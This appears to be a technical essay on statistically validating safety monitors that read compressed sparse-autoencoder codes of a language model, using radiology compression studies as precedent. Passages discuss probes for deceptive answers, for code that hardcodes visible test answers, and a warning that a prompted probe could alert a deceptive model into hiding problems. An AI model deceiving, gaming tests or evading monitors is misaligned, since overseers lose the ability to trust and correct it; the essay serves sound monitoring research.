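Researchers often mistake the lack of a significant difference for evidence of equivalence. May, Guillerman and colleagues (2018), in *Unfounded conclusions of equivalence in diagnostic accuracy studies*, call this mistake pervasive in pediatric radiology abstracts. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies that investigated or concluded equivalence, 59 of which claimed it because an ordinary test found no significant difference. Research on compressed language models has a similar problem. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none stated in advance how much loss would be acceptable.

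A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the loss is at least as large as the margin and asks whether the data rule this out. In practice, researchers compute a 95% interval for the loss and accept the compression only if the whole interval lies below the margin. If the true loss equals the margin, this procedure wrongly accepts the compression 2.5% of the time. With a margin of 2 points, the two tests can disagree in both directions:

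| 95% interval for the loss, in points | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | No significant difference | Pass |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | Significant loss | Pass, because the loss is real but tolerable |
| −2 to 6 | No significant difference | Fail, because the study is too small to tell |
| 3 to 7 | Significant loss | Fail, because the loss is too large |

### The pan-Canadian study

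The Canadian compression limits come from an unusually large study, *Pan-Canadian Evaluation of Irreversible Compression Ratios* (Koff, Bak and colleagues, 2009). It tested JPEG and JPEG 2000 on five types of imaging and seven areas of the body. According to HealthManagement (2012), the study involved more than 100 radiologists, more than 2,500 examinations and 23 reading sessions, each with at least five radiologists.

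AuntMinnie's *Canadian research finds no loss with lossy compression* (2007) describes the procedure. Each reader received 70 images, with four abnormal images for every normal one. The reader chose a diagnosis from a list, marked its location and rated their confidence. In a separate task, readers compared compressed images with the originals and rated the damage. In the diagnostic task, no reader saw the same image at more than one compression level. This avoided memory effects but gave up the advantage of comparing compression levels on the same cases.

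The total number of readers makes the study look more powerful than it was for any single task. The evidence on brain CT, for example, comes from one session that may have had only about five readers. When 21 sessions were complete, the researchers had found no differences in 18 of them. In one exception, readers caught 97% of abnormalities in skeletal radiographs compressed 30 to 1 with JPEG, but 85% with JPEG 2000. This fits the lower Canadian limit for JPEG 2000 on those images.

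Norman, Bak and Matos (2010) answered questions about the study's power in *Letter to the Editor Re*. They pooled all body areas and types of imaging, found that compression changed sensitivity by less than 0.1 points on average, and reported 99% power to detect a 3.5-point change. This is good evidence about the average, but a 10-point loss in one of 21 areas would move the average by only about half a point.

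Eight of the original paper's 42 comparisons were significant at the 5% level. In their letter, Norman and colleagues also pointed out that at least one was likely to be significant by chance, though they allowed that some of the differences might be real. Chance alone would produce about two significant results on average, and eight or more only about once in 1,000 studies if the comparisons were independent. The comparisons probably weren't independent, and some of the differences favoured compressed images, so this calculation doesn't show that compression did harm.

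### A nine-point drop that was "not significant"

In the thin-slice CT study of 2012, 25 radiologists each read 70 scans in one of four specialties. Ten scans were uncompressed, 30 were compressed with JPEG and 30 with JPEG 2000, at ratios of 6, 9 and 12 to 1.

| | Readings | Accuracy | Loss, in points | Naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 250 | 0.69 | | |
| JPEG | 750 | 0.60 | 9 | 2 to 16 |
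| JPEG 2000 | 750 | 0.62 | 6.5 | 0 to 13 |

Koff reported a p-value of 0.478 for the type of compression and concluded that compression had no significant effect on accuracy, "despite the apparent reduction overall". The paper recommends both methods at the ratios tested. It gives no confidence interval for the loss, but its published figures allow a rough one. For JPEG, the standard error of the difference is

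$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{250} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{750}} \approx 0.034,$$

so the 95% interval is 9 points plus or minus about 7. It cannot exclude a serious loss.

This interval is too narrow, because it treats the 1,000 readings as independent. About six radiologists read each scan, and a hard scan may have misled all six. The four sets of 70 scans apparently contained only about 40 different uncompressed scans in total. If $m$ readings of the same scan have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of about

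$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With six readings and a correlation of 0.3, chosen here for illustration, the factor is 2.5 and the interval widens to between −2 and 20 points. The data are therefore compatible with no loss and with a loss too large for any hospital to accept. The interval still does not account for differences in how compression affects individual readers.

The study also does not show that compression caused the drop. Each condition used different scans, so the uncompressed ones may have been easier to read. Accuracy with JPEG was higher at the highest compression ratio (0.66) than at the medium one (0.57), though one would expect heavier compression to do more harm. However, accuracy was highest on uncompressed scans in all four specialties. A study that showed each scan in several versions, either to different readers or to the same readers after a long gap, could have separated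 the effect of compression from the difficulty of the scans.

Koff also corrected for calculating 75 p-values by requiring each to be below 0.0007. Twelve were below 0.05, but none met the stricter standard. This correction reduces the risk of falsely concluding that compression does harm, but it also makes a real loss easier to dismiss, so it is the wrong correction when the aim is to show that compression is safe.

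### A non-inferiority test with the wrong endpoint for diagnosis

In *Perceived Sufficiency of Full-Field Digital Mammograms*, Destounis, Somerville and colleagues (2010) used a better statistical method, with a margin of 5 percentage points set in advance. Fifteen radiologists viewed 100 mammograms, half from women with cancer, two versions at a time on two monitors. They compared lossless images with images compressed 20 to 1, lossless images with images compressed 40 to 1, and the two lossy versions with each other.

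Because they made three comparisons, Destounis and colleagues used 98.33% intervals instead of 95% ones. The wider intervals make compression harder to approve, as they should. At 40 to 1 compression, the interval excluded any loss greater than 0.23 points, which is far below the margin. At 20 to 1, the ratings of the paired images were always the same, so the estimated loss was zero and the method could not produce an interval.

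However, the radiologists judged whether each image was good enough to compare with the following year's mammogram, not whether it showed cancer. They accepted over 97% of images at every compression level. Seeing both versions side by side probably also encouraged them to give both the same answer. Destounis and colleagues state that they did not study diagnostic accuracy, and cite another study in which JPEG 2000 compression above 15 to 1 affected the detection of microcalcifications.

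A non-inferiority test supports a conclusion only about the outcome it measures. For a monitor, that outcome should be the detection rate at the intended operating point, not AUROC.

### What takes the place of readers

If an operator wants to approve one particular monitor and run it unchanged, that monitor is a fixed reader, and only the test cases are randomly sampled. The operator needs many cases but no other monitors of the same kind.

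Training also becomes a source of variation if the operator plans to retrain the monitor regularly, or wants to claim that monitors on sparse codes generally work as well as those on raw signals. *Assessment of Multiple-Biomarker Classifiers* (2019) recommends counting this variation when assessing medical classifiers. Designers can be expected to keep collecting data and updating their classifier, even though they sometimes argue that it is "frozen".

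*Individual predictions matter* (2019) compared 50 neural networks that differed in the order of their training data and found that their estimates of the probability of pneumonia for a single radiograph varied substantially. Singh compared two methods of compressing the same language models. Both methods use a small sample of text to adjust the compression, and changing that sample reversed which one did better in 5 of 8 tests.

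For a monitor, the counterparts of readers are the sample of labelled examples used to train the probe, the random seed of the training run, and the dictionary. A linear probe trained by logistic regression usually has almost the same weights whatever the seed, so drawing new samples of labelled examples is more informative than repeating the run with new seeds. For each sample, the operator can train one probe on the raw signals and another on the compressed signals, then calculate how much accuracy is lost to compression.

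Varying the dictionary takes more resources than varying the probe, but training more probes can't replace testing more dictionaries. A hundred probes trained on one dictionary all lack whatever information that dictionary lost, so they provide evidence about only that dictionary.

Suppose the true loss averages zero across dictionaries but has a standard deviation of 2 points. Even with unlimited test cases, a study of five dictionaries would typically give a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points for the average loss, which is too wide to rule out a 2-point loss. Twenty dictionaries would narrow it to about ±0.9. Hillis and Schartz found the same problem with three readers and 2,000 cases.

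A small average loss across dictionaries would also not guarantee that any one dictionary is good. If the losses follow a normal curve, about one dictionary in six would lose more than 2 points. Testing several dictionaries can justify the method used to train them, but the operator still has to test the one that the monitor will use.

### Why both monitors should judge the same cases

Monitors have no memory of earlier cases, so both can score the same conversations without a waiting period. Suppose an operator runs a raw and a compressed monitor on 1,000 harmful conversations, with these results:

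| | Compressed monitor catches | Compressed monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw monitor catches** | 870 | 30 |
| **Raw monitor misses** | 20 | 80 |

The detection rates are 90% and 89%, a loss of 1 percentage point. Only the 50 discordant pairs, the conversations that one monitor caught and the other missed, provide evidence about which monitor is better. If the monitors were equally good, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either one. A 30 to 20 split against the compressed monitor, or a worse one, would then occur about 10% of the time, so the loss is not statistically significant. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies this test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, to compressed language models.

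For the non-inferiority test, let $d$ be the share of discordant pairs, $\ell$ the measured loss and $n$ the number of harmful cases. The 95% interval is approximately

$$\ell \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d-\ell^2}{n}},$$

which runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points here. The compressed monitor passes with a 3-point margin but not with a 2-point one.

If the operator had used 1,000 different conversations for each monitor, the interval would have been −1.7 to 3.7 points, and the monitor would have failed with either margin. Pairing helps because cases that are easy or hard for both monitors no longer add noise. In an example from Kübler and colleagues, where accuracy is near 50% and disagreement occurs on 10% of items, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

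It also helps to read the discordant pairs, because two monitors with the same detection rate can miss different conversations. Singh found a similar pattern in 1,707 published comparisons between compressed language models and their originals. Accuracy was identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. If most of the 30 conversations that only the raw monitor caught are in one language or on one topic, the operator should test that group again with new cases.

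### How many harmful cases

The operator can calculate the number of harmful cases before the test. If the two monitors truly have the same detection rate, a paired non-inferiority test needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\, d}{m^2}$$

cases, where $m$ is now the margin. The value of $z_\alpha$ depends on the accepted risk of approving a monitor that is worse by the full margin, and $z_\beta$ on the power, which is the chance of approving one that is equally good. With a 2.5% risk and 90% power, they are 1.96 and 1.28, and the squared sum is about 10.5.

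| Margin | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5,254 | 10,507 | 21,015 |
| 2 points | 1,313 | 2,627 | 5,254 |
| 3 points | 584 | 1,167 | 2,335 |
| 5 points | 210 | 420 | 841 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. The 0.3-point margin that followed from valuing each miss at $10,000 would require about 58,000 harmful cases, even with only 5% discordant pairs. An operator with 60 verified examples of a rare danger could use a margin no smaller than about 9 points. The formula is less reliable for small samples, and an exact calculation is safer for a study of 210 cases, which would include only about ten discordant pairs.

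Using separate cases for each monitor would be far more expensive. With a 90% detection rate and a 2-point margin, each monitor would need

$$\frac{10.5 \times 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.02^2} \approx 4{,}700$$

harmful cases, or about 9,400 in total instead of 1,313.

The share of discordant pairs is hard to guess, even from the difficulty of the cases. Singh found that compressed models typically disagreed with their originals on 4.8% of items in GPQA, a very hard science test, and on 14% in MMLU, an easier general one. The easier test therefore needs nearly three times as many items. An operator can estimate the share with a pilot test but should allow for error. If 10 of 200 pilot cases are discordant, the estimate is 5%, but the true share could plausibly be 9%. A 2-point margin would then require about 2,400 cases instead of 1,313.

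Singh's sample sizes come from the same formula, with a 5% risk and an intended power of 80%. They are large enough for a one-sided non-inferiority test with those settings, but they are meant for a test that has to rule out a gain as well as a loss. At these sizes, that test has a power of only about 60% when the models are equally good.

The assumption that the monitors are equally good matters even more. If compression costs 1 point of accuracy and the margin is 2, the true loss is only 1 point below the margin, and the requirement rises from 1,313 cases to about 5,250. Hillis and Schartz's non-inferiority example assumes instead that the new method is better by 0.02 in AUROC. With a margin of 0.03, the true difference is 0.05 from the margin, and the study needs only 213 cases with five readers. An operator should not assume such an advantage for a compressed monitor without evidence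 from a pilot.

The operator also should not adjust the margin to fit the results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) discloses that its 3-point margin was chosen after the data were seen, so its non-inferiority results are weaker evidence than they would be if the margin had been fixed beforehand.

All these numbers refer to independent cases. Suppose the operator writes 131 harmful requests and has a model reword each one ten times, for 1,310 cases. If the difference between the monitors has a correlation of 0.5 across versions of the same request, the variance of the average difference is 5.5 times as large as it would be with independent cases, so the set gives only as much precision as about 240 independent cases. *SemanticFold* has a similar problem because several compressors answer the same prompt, and it resamples whole prompts to calculate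 its intervals.

### How many harmless cases

Verifying a 0.1% false alarm rate requires 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent cases is $(1-f)^n$. For 3,000 cases, this chance falls to 5% when $f$ is about 0.1%, which is therefore the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate. A single false alarm would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

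Comparing two monitors at such low rates takes many more cases. Suppose each has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and half of each monitor's false alarms are on conversations the other does not flag, so the two disagree on 0.1% of harmless conversations. If the operator will accept an increase of at most 0.05 percentage points, or about 500 more false alarms a day in a million conversations, the formula gives about 42,000 harmless cases. Ordinary traffic can supply these, but someone has to check the conversations that either monitor flags, in case some are harmful.

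## Comparing monitors on sparse codes with monitors on raw activations

With enough test cases, an operator can train one probe on raw activations and another on sparse codes, run both at the same false alarm rate, and count the cases that one flags and the other doesn't. This shows how much compression reduces detection, but not why. A few more probes on the same cases can show whether the signal is missing from the code or just hard to learn from it.

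### Six inputs from the same cases

| Input to the probe | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | How well the monitor can do without compression |
| All dictionary scores, before the sparsity rule | What the sparsity rule costs, when compared with the code |
| Sparse code | How well the proposed monitor does |
| Reconstruction | How much of the signal survives decoding |
| Residual | Whether the reconstruction leaves out some of the signal |
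| Text alone | Whether the monitor needs activations at all |

Tillman and Mossing tested four of these inputs, leaving out the reconstruction and the residual. For their text baseline, they asked the model questions such as whether a passage contained harassment, and compared the strength of its "yes" and "no" answers.

On a single token, a linear probe on the full list of dictionary scores can do exactly what one on raw activations can, because the sparsity rule has not yet discarded anything. The scores are more useful when the monitor pools over a whole text, because the operator can pool scores and codes in the same way and attribute any difference to the sparsity rule. Tillman and Mossing made this comparison with max-pooling and found no substantial difference, which suggests that the sparsity rule removed little that their pooled probes needed.

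The residual shows where the signal of an existing raw probe has gone. For fixed weights $w$, the score splits into two parts:

$$w\cdot x + b = (w\cdot \hat{x} + b) + w\cdot r.$$

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied this split to a published probe for Qwen3-8B, an open model. The probe detects code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding their answers. Its score margin was 3.84 on raw activations, 1.00 on the reconstruction and 2.84 on the residual, the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The residual therefore held 74% of the signal. Removing 50 dictionary entries that supported the probe flipped 32.7% of its predictions on reconstructions, but only 2.1% on raw activations. The dictionary came from Qwen Scope, the collection where Delisle and Tan found that total variance scores most understated content error.

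This is a clear warning about that dictionary, but it doesn't prove that a monitor on its codes would fail, because Tiwari and colleagues tested a probe trained on raw activations. A probe retrained on the codes might find other evidence of hardcoding. The six-way comparison would settle whether it does. Its most informative patterns are the following.

| Pattern of results | Likely explanation | What to do next |
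|---|---|---|
| Raw and residual probes work, code probe doesn't | Compression discarded the signal | Try another dictionary or keep raw activations |
| Pooled scores work, pooled codes don't | The sparsity rule drops weak but useful entries | Keep more entries per token |
| Code probe works, reconstruction probe doesn't | Decoding merges entries that the probe can tell apart | Nothing, since the monitor doesn't use the reconstruction |
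| Code and residual probes both work | The signal exists in several places | Check whether adding the residual improves the code probe |
| Code probe beats raw probe | The code is easier to learn from, or the raw probe is weak | Improve the raw probe and compare again |
| Text classifier matches all the probes | The text gives the answer away | Look for surface cues, and consider monitoring the text |
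| No probe works | The labels, layer or task definition may be at fault | Fix these before judging compression |

A probe on the residual can work even when a monitor on the code loses nothing. The activations may represent a threat of violence in several directions, with one kept in the code and another left in the residual. The operator can check for this by training a probe on the code and residual together. If it catches no more cases than a probe on the code alone, the signal in the residual is redundant for this task.

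Two bad monitors can also look equivalent. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared raw and sparse-code probes for deception at the same layer of Gemma-2-27B. They trained the probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four others. For logistic regression, the AUROCs were:

| Test set | Raw activations | Sparse codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be human or an AI | 0.67 | 0.67 |
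| Concealing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the two representations perform similarly, but neither probe was useful on three of the four test sets. A sparse code that had lost all the relevant information would also have scored an AUROC of about 0.5. Better evidence comes from probes trained on part of each test set, after a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. Their AUROCs were 0.92 with either input on the first set, and 0.79 against 0.76 on the last. In these tests, compression preserved most of the signal that a probe could learn.

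Moustafa and colleagues also report that, at a default threshold of 0.5, logistic regression caught 32% of the lies about dangerous knowledge using raw activations and 13% using codes. They don't report the false alarm rates at that threshold, so the probe on codes may have caught fewer lies because it flagged fewer responses overall, including honest ones.

### Equal layers, labels and tuning

Raw and sparse-code probes should read the same layer if the aim is to measure the effect of compression. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tests classifiers for malicious prompts, used raw activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B but sparse codes from layer 27, the deepest layer with a ready-made dictionary. A difference between those classifiers could therefore come from the layer rather than from compression. An operator could train one raw probe at layer 27 and another at the best available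 layer. The first would isolate the effect of compression, and the second would show how much performance the operator loses by needing a dictionary.

Both probes also need the same labelled examples, and the operator must keep related examples together when splitting them into training and test sets. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this well. It groups near-duplicate prompts before splitting 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts, and keeps every altered version of a prompt in the same split as the original. It sets the alarm threshold on harmless validation prompts, aiming for at most 5% false alarms, and does not use test results to choose settings.

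Tuning the two monitors equally means putting the same effort into finding the best settings for each. Probes usually have a penalty on large weights, controlled by a parameter called $C$. Tillman and Mossing found that the best value was about 0.1 for sparse codes and 0.001 for raw activations. Using the same value for both would have made at least one probe perform worse than it could.

Tuning can also change which dictionary entries seem important. Tiwari and colleagues varied $C$ for a raw probe that detected false answers. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 dictionary entries most closely aligned with its weights changed almost completely between the weakest and strongest penalties. If an auditor uses those entries to explain the monitor, the explanation may depend on an arbitrary choice of $C$.

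Before training a sparse-code probe, the operator usually selects the entries that differ most between harmful and harmless examples. This step can leak information from the test data into the probe. With ten harmful texts, ten harmless texts, and a dictionary of 512,000 entries that each have a 50% chance of being active in any text, about one entry on average will separate the twenty texts perfectly by chance. If the operator selects entries using all twenty texts and then tests on some of them, that entry will appear to detect harmful text. Real entries are active less often, which changes how many separate the texts by chance but doesn't remove the problem. Delisle and Tan avoided this leak by repeating the selection and scaling of entries within each training fold, the part of the data used for training in one round of cross-validation.

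Choosing among dictionaries has the same danger. If ten dictionaries are equally good and each test result has independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best result will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The operator should choose the dictionary on validation cases and use the final test cases only once.

Tuning is hardest when harmful examples are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of probes on 1 to 10 positive examples of spam or dishonesty in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. In their main tests they fixed the settings in advance, because an operator with so few positives could hardly spare any for validation. Using all the available negative examples, instead of only as many as there were positives, raised the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate by an average of 9.3 points on spam and 3.4 points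 on dishonesty for the five best probes. The gain did not reliably carry over to spam in text messages.

The researchers also had a language model write extra spam examples. Probes on sparse codes kept improving with ten or twenty times as many examples, while linear probes on raw activations levelled off and another simple type of probe got much worse. The amount of synthetic data a researcher chooses to add could therefore change which input looks better. In a fair comparison, the operator would train probes on both inputs with the same examples and try several amounts of synthetic data.

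### When compression should help

A sparse code could help a probe by giving it fewer irrelevant numbers to learn from, even though the code adds no information. Similarly, a radiologist may see a faint lesion more easily after software has smoothed out the noise in an image.

Suppose raw activation vectors have 4,096 numbers with the same random variation in each, and harmful and harmless text differ by four standard deviations in one direction. A simple probe estimates this direction by subtracting the average harmless vector from the average harmful one. With $n$ examples of each kind, $p$ numbers per vector and a true difference of $\delta$ standard deviations, the resulting scores separate the two kinds of text by about

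$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2p/n}}$$

standard deviations. The term $2p/n$ is the error from estimating $p$ averages with few examples. Now suppose a code narrows the search to 100 relevant entries but reduces the difference from four standard deviations to three.

| Examples of each kind | AUROC, raw | AUROC, code | Detection at 0.1% false alarms, raw | Detection at 0.1% false alarms, code |
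|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.652 | 0.881 | 0.6% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.874 | 0.972 | 7% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.982 | 56% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 79% | 46% |

The monitor on the sparse code is much better than the one on raw activations with 100 examples of each kind, and much worse with 10,000. Experiments that disagree about sparse codes can therefore both be correct if they used different numbers of labels. The better choice may also change for an operator who tests with few labels and later collects many.

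The example favors the code by assuming that the dictionary represents the concept and that someone can find the 100 relevant entries without using labels. If the dictionary has dropped the concept, the code's AUROC is 0.5 however many labels there are. The example also favors the code by assuming that raw activations vary equally in every direction. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so discarding the minor directions can make a raw probe easier to train.

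Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They ran their main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B. For raw activations, they used five kinds of classifiers with ten settings each. One kind first reduces the activations to their main directions of variation, so the sparse codes were also compared with another form of compression.

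The comparison simulated a practitioner's choice of monitor. For each task, the classifier on raw activations with the best validation score was selected, and its test AUROC was recorded. The selection was then repeated with sparse-code probes added to the candidates. The change in test AUROC measures the practical value of having sparse codes available. This is a better measure than how often the best of many sparse-code probes wins on the test set, because a practitioner can't use the test set to choose.

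With plenty of balanced data, validation selected a sparse-code probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions that should have favoured sparse codes, reducing the training set to as few as two examples and varying the share of positives from 5% to 95%. Validation selected sparse-code probes for up to 40 tasks, but having them as an option did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting.

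They also reversed up to half of the training labels at random. Because validation on wrong labels could not reliably pick the better method, they compared one sparse-code probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations. The sparse-code probe again had no advantage on average.

One exception was a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a majority of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a sparse-code probe using one dictionary entry agreed with the language models most often, followed by one using 128 entries and then the raw probe. A probe with only one entry has little capacity to learn the labellers' mistakes. Across all sentences, however, the methods had about the same accuracy. Operators with unreliable labels therefore have some reason to try a very small sparse-code probe, but they have more reason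 to fix the labels.

### Pooling and the disappearing advantage

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that sparse-code probes slightly outperformed raw ones. They had max-pooled both, which suits dictionary entries much better than raw coordinates. To see how much this mattered, Kantamneni and colleagues gave the raw probe a more suitable way to use the whole text, called attention pooling. Its score is

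$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v\cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{q\cdot x_u}},$$

where $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. The probe learns $v$, which scores each token, and $q$, which determines how much weight each token gets. It can therefore concentrate on one threatening sentence in a long text without treating individual raw coordinates as meaningful.

| Comparison | How often sparse codes won |
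|---|---|
| Both read the last token | 2.2% |
| Codes pooled over the text, raw activations at the last token | 19.6% |
| Each uses the better of pooled and last-token probes | 8.7% |

Sparse codes look nine times as successful in the second row as in the first, largely because the code probe uses the whole text and the raw probe uses one token. The fairer comparison in the last row removes more than half of those wins, but 8.7% is still higher than 2.2%, so pooled codes may suit a few tasks particularly well.

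Tillman and Mossing report the most favourable results for sparse codes on a large commercial model, GPT-4o. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence and incorrect factual answers, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Without a task prompt, probes on pooled sparse codes generally beat probes on the last token's raw activations.

Film reviews were the exception when labels were scarce. Sparse-code probes did better on them when they read only the last token, where the model probably summarizes the review's sentiment, because pooling had added noise from the rest of the text. This supports Tillman and Mossing's view that pooling, not the sparse autoencoder, was the problem.

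They did not include an attention-pooled raw probe, so some of the sparse-code probe's advantage may come from pooling over the whole text. The simpler pooling methods they tried on raw activations did worse than using the last token. Their results therefore show that a pooled sparse-code probe can beat a simple raw probe on realistic moderation tasks, but not whether it would beat a good pooled raw probe.

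Asking the model a question about the text is another way to bring information from the whole text to the last token. Tillman and Mossing appended a question, such as whether the passage contained violence, then trained a raw probe on the last token's activations. This prompted probe was the most accurate with few labels and comparable to sparse-code probes with many. Combining the two methods brought no substantial gain. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probes when the operator has enough compute for the added question, and sparse-code probes when it only has enough to train a dictionary in advance.

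The prompted probe requires the model to process the text again with the question added, so it is not simply a better raw monitor. An operator should report it separately from probes that use activations the model has already computed. Tillman and Mossing also point out that the question could alert a deceptive model to the monitoring and lead it to hide a problem. An ordinary probe on raw activations or codes does not alert the model in this way.

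The comparison used AUROC, so an operator would still have to test the detection rate at the chosen threshold. Assuming 5% discordant pairs, the paired sample-size formula shows that the harassment test set's 149 positive cases are enough to test a non-inferiority margin of about 6 points, and the 222 violence cases a margin of about 5 points. The harassment set's 373 negative cases are also too few to verify a very low false alarm rate, because even with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 0.8%. These test sets are a reasonable size for comparing research methods, but too small for approving a monitor that is allowed to lose only a point or two.

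In the same paper, Tillman and Mossing mention informally that a text baseline, a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation on a larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence. If such a model is available and cheap enough, an operator may not need either kind of activation monitor for those categories.

### Unfamiliar languages and attacks

Testing monitors only on inputs similar to their training data can miss a disadvantage of sparse codes that appears only when the inputs change. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on sparse codes and on raw activations for eight tasks, then tested them on altered versions of the data, such as translations. The probes on raw activations generally did better.

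One probing task was to detect whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single dictionary entry did this with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC on French translations was only 0.64. The entry was much more active on the English phrase than on translations into other languages, and it did not activate on the French one at all. An auditor could reasonably have labelled it "living rooms" and expected it to work in French. Including translated cases in the stress set would reveal such a failure.

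Tillman and Mossing's results on unfamiliar text were more mixed. They trained probes on English or on one type of conversation, then tested them on other languages or other types of conversation. In two of four settings, sparse-code probes did worse on the new text than raw probes that had performed similarly on the familiar text. Prompted probes matched or beat the raw probes in all four settings.

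Google DeepMind's interpretability team had expected probes on sparse codes to handle unfamiliar cases better than probes on raw activations, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful entries should learn the concept and ignore accidental patterns in the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this in 2025 on harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, some disguised with jailbreaks. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, including jailbreaks absent from the training data.

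The linear probe on raw activations was almost perfect, even on the new attacks. Probes using one dictionary entry did worse. Probes using five or more entries were almost perfect on familiar cases, but their performance dropped more than the raw-activation probe's on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

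The sparse-code probes in this experiment used at most 50 entries, so the gap includes losses from both compression and selecting so few entries. In a separate comparison that isolates compression, probes trained on the full reconstruction generally did slightly worse than probes trained on raw activations, so the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information. This loss seems to have been small, and an operator could probably reduce the rest of the gap by using more of the code.

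Sparse codes also helped the raw probes indirectly. While inspecting dictionary entries, the team noticed that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the main test, which removed shortcuts that the raw probe might have learned. Kantamneni and colleagues found that inspecting the texts that most activate a raw probe can also reveal such flaws. Still, an operator may find it convenient to keep a dictionary for checking the data, even if the monitor uses raw activations.

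Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment was a poor test of sparse autoencoders. Even a perfect dictionary might not help a probe generalize, because its concepts don't necessarily make the classification simpler. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the entries, for instance by removing those that track an irrelevant cue.

This is a good objection to drawing conclusions about interpretability from probe scores. It matters less to an operator, who needs to know whether a particular monitor catches harmful requests. The objection also suggests testing another version of the sparse-code monitor, in which an auditor removes suspicious entries before the final training run. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks, using a language model to rank entries by relevance. Removing the less relevant entries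 improved AUROC on altered text by 0.024 and 0.052 in two tasks, but the third needed all eight of its entries. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by altering the text.

### Why the studies disagree

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and concluded that they disagree about classification partly because they use different baselines. Sparse-code classifiers compared favourably with raw activations at the last token on Gemma models, but their apparent advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues added attention pooling.

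However, pooling may not explain the whole disagreement, according to the review. The studies also used different models, data, classifiers and rules for selecting entries. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that baselines matter by changing only the baseline, but researchers would also have to vary the other choices one at a time to explain why two separate studies disagree.

Lamsiyah and colleagues propose fixed training, validation and test sets, several dictionaries with the same rules for selecting entries, and probes on raw activations with the same labels and tuning budget. Varying the number of labels and the pooling method separately would be the most useful addition for an operator. If a sparse code outperforms raw activations only with 20 examples and last-token activations, collecting 500 more examples or adding attention pooling might improve the monitor more than training a dictionary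 would.

They recommend starting with a well-tuned raw probe when the target is already known. A monitor for a defined kind of content has a known target, so the evidence so far favors a raw probe unless the sparse code is shown to do better. The case for a code is stronger when its dictionary also serves other purposes, such as searching old traffic or investigating a new kind of misuse. The sparse-code monitor can then perform worse than the raw one, but by no more than the margin the operator set beforehand.

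## Retesting when the data, the model or the compression changes

A monitor passes this comparison for one language model, one dictionary and one collection of text. Any of these may change within months, and the result may then no longer hold. Medical imaging offers some evidence of how far such results carry over. The radiology guidelines mostly left out software that reads scans, but researchers have since tested several algorithms on compressed images.

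### A different limit for each algorithm

Jo, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of image compression on deep learning-based mammogram classification*, trained small neural networks to classify mammograms as malignant or not. They used 9,111 mammograms from one Korean cancer centre and compressed them with JPEG 2000 at ratios from 15 to 1 up to 11,000 to 1. Each network learned from images at a single ratio, and the team then tested it at all of them. These are some of the AUROCs:

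| Ratio in training | Tested on uncompressed images | Tested at 1,000 | Tested at 5,000 | Tested at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

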